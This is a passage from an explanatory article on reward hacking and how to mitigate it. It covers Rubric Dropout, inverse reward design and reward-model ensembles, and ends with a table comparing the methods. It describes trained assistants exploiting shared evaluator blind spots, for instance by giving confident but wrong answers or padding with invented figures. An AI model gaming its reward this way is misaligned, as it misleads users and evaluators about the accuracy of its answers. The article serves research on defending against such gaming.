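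The largest gains came on criteria that call for substance. For the largest medical model, the pass rate for considering the patient's context rose from 31.3 to 44.0 per cent, while the rate for communication barely changed. Still, randomly removing criteria doesn't change the average weight of any criterion, and it can't add a quality that the full rubric leaves out.

### Treating the reward as evidence

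All the methods so far take the reward as given. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats it as a clue to what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and keeps it because it works there. The probability of choosing reward *r* when the true value weights are *w* is therefore roughly

$$P(r\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\kappa\,V_w(\pi_r)\big)$$

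where *V<sub>w</sub>*(π<sub>r</sub>) is the true value of the behaviour that *r* produces in those situations, and κ measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns the stated reward into probabilities for the true weights.

In the standard example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, and none of the test maps contains lava. The reward is equally consistent with true objectives that differ only in how bad lava is. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

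The assistant could reason in the same way if its designer had tested the reward only on questions so easy that every answer was accurate. The reward for presentation would then provide no information about accuracy. An assistant that thought accuracy equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 would give it a weight of 0.5. It would put 80 per cent of its effort into presentation and 20 per cent into accuracy, for a true value of 1.34 instead of 1. Although no evaluator sees accuracy, the assistant may have some idea of which figures it invented.

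But the formula assumes that the designer would have noticed bad results in testing. Suppose accuracy suffered on hard test questions, but the designer couldn't tell and kept the reward. The assistant would then wrongly infer that the designer doesn't care about accuracy. To avoid this mistake, it would have to replace the true value in the formula with the value as it appeared to the designer, which requires the same knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs as belief-aware learning. It would also have to include accuracy among the things the designer might want.

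### Ensembles and shared blind spots

Developers can also estimate uncertainty from disagreement between reward models. They train several models, each from a different random start or on different data, and lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it. A common rule takes the average of the models' scores and subtracts some multiple of their standard deviation. Here five models score three answers, and the rule subtracts one standard deviation.

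| Answer | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and plain | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| Full of odd formatting | 5, 1, 6, 0, 3 | 3.0 | 2.28 | 0.72 |
| Confident and wrong | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 2.94 |

The first reward model alone would have ranked the oddly formatted answer highest. The ensemble ranks it lower because its models were not trained on such answers and their scores diverge. But the ensemble gives its highest reward to the confident wrong answer.

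To see why, split each model's score into the true value *V*, an error *c* that all the models share, and an error *u<sub>k</sub>* of its own:

$$R_k=V+c+u_k$$

The models' disagreement about an answer depends only on their individual errors, *u<sub>k</sub>*. Averaging over more models reduces the effect of these errors but not the shared error, *c*. If all the models learned from people who mistook confidence for accuracy, they agree about confident answers and the rule subtracts nothing. The developers need a model with different information, such as one trained on verdicts from people who had checked the facts, but collecting those verdicts requires observing the hidden outcome.

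*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports using ensembles against ordinary errors in reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues write in the title of a paper from the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for the reward. Yang and colleagues compare Rubric Dropout to an ensemble that needs little compute, since each random part of the rubric acts as a slightly different reward. Rubric Dropout shares a weakness with ensembles, because no part of the rubric contains what the whole rubric omits.

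### The methods compared

The effects below come from different tasks, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it corrects | Measured effect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How far the agent can move before the reward misleads | Exploits far from the starting behaviour | With an AI judge, 55.5% accuracy against 1.9%; with rules, 44.2% against 52.1% on a smaller model | Holds back real improvement too |
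| Early stopping | True quality, at intervals | Decline late in training | In science, a peak of 67.5 against a late average of 50.4 | Nobody can see the peak of a hidden outcome |
| Cap on a visible dimension | The level at which more stops helping | Too much effort on that dimension | Better evaluation results, according to Moskovitz and colleagues | Spare effort may not go to the hidden outcome |
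| Minimum standards (Robust Rubric Rewards) | Which criteria are essential, and how to check them | Failures that other successes would offset | 0.8 to 1.7 points above training on verified answers, with other changes included | No protection for unlisted standards |
| Penalties for errors | How often the evaluator catches them | Padding with unreliable claims | Penalties alone matched standard training in mathematics | Omissions and undetected errors |
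| Rubric Dropout | A rubric with enough criteria | Tricks that satisfy one criterion | With the largest model, up to 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine | Slows the decline without ending it |
| Inverse reward design | What the designer might want, and what testing would have revealed | Aims that never mattered in testing | Demonstrated in small simulated worlds | Takes a designer's blind spot for indifference |
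| Ensemble of reward models | Several models with different errors | Errors peculiar to one model | Reduces reward hacking without eliminating it | Blind spots that all the models share |
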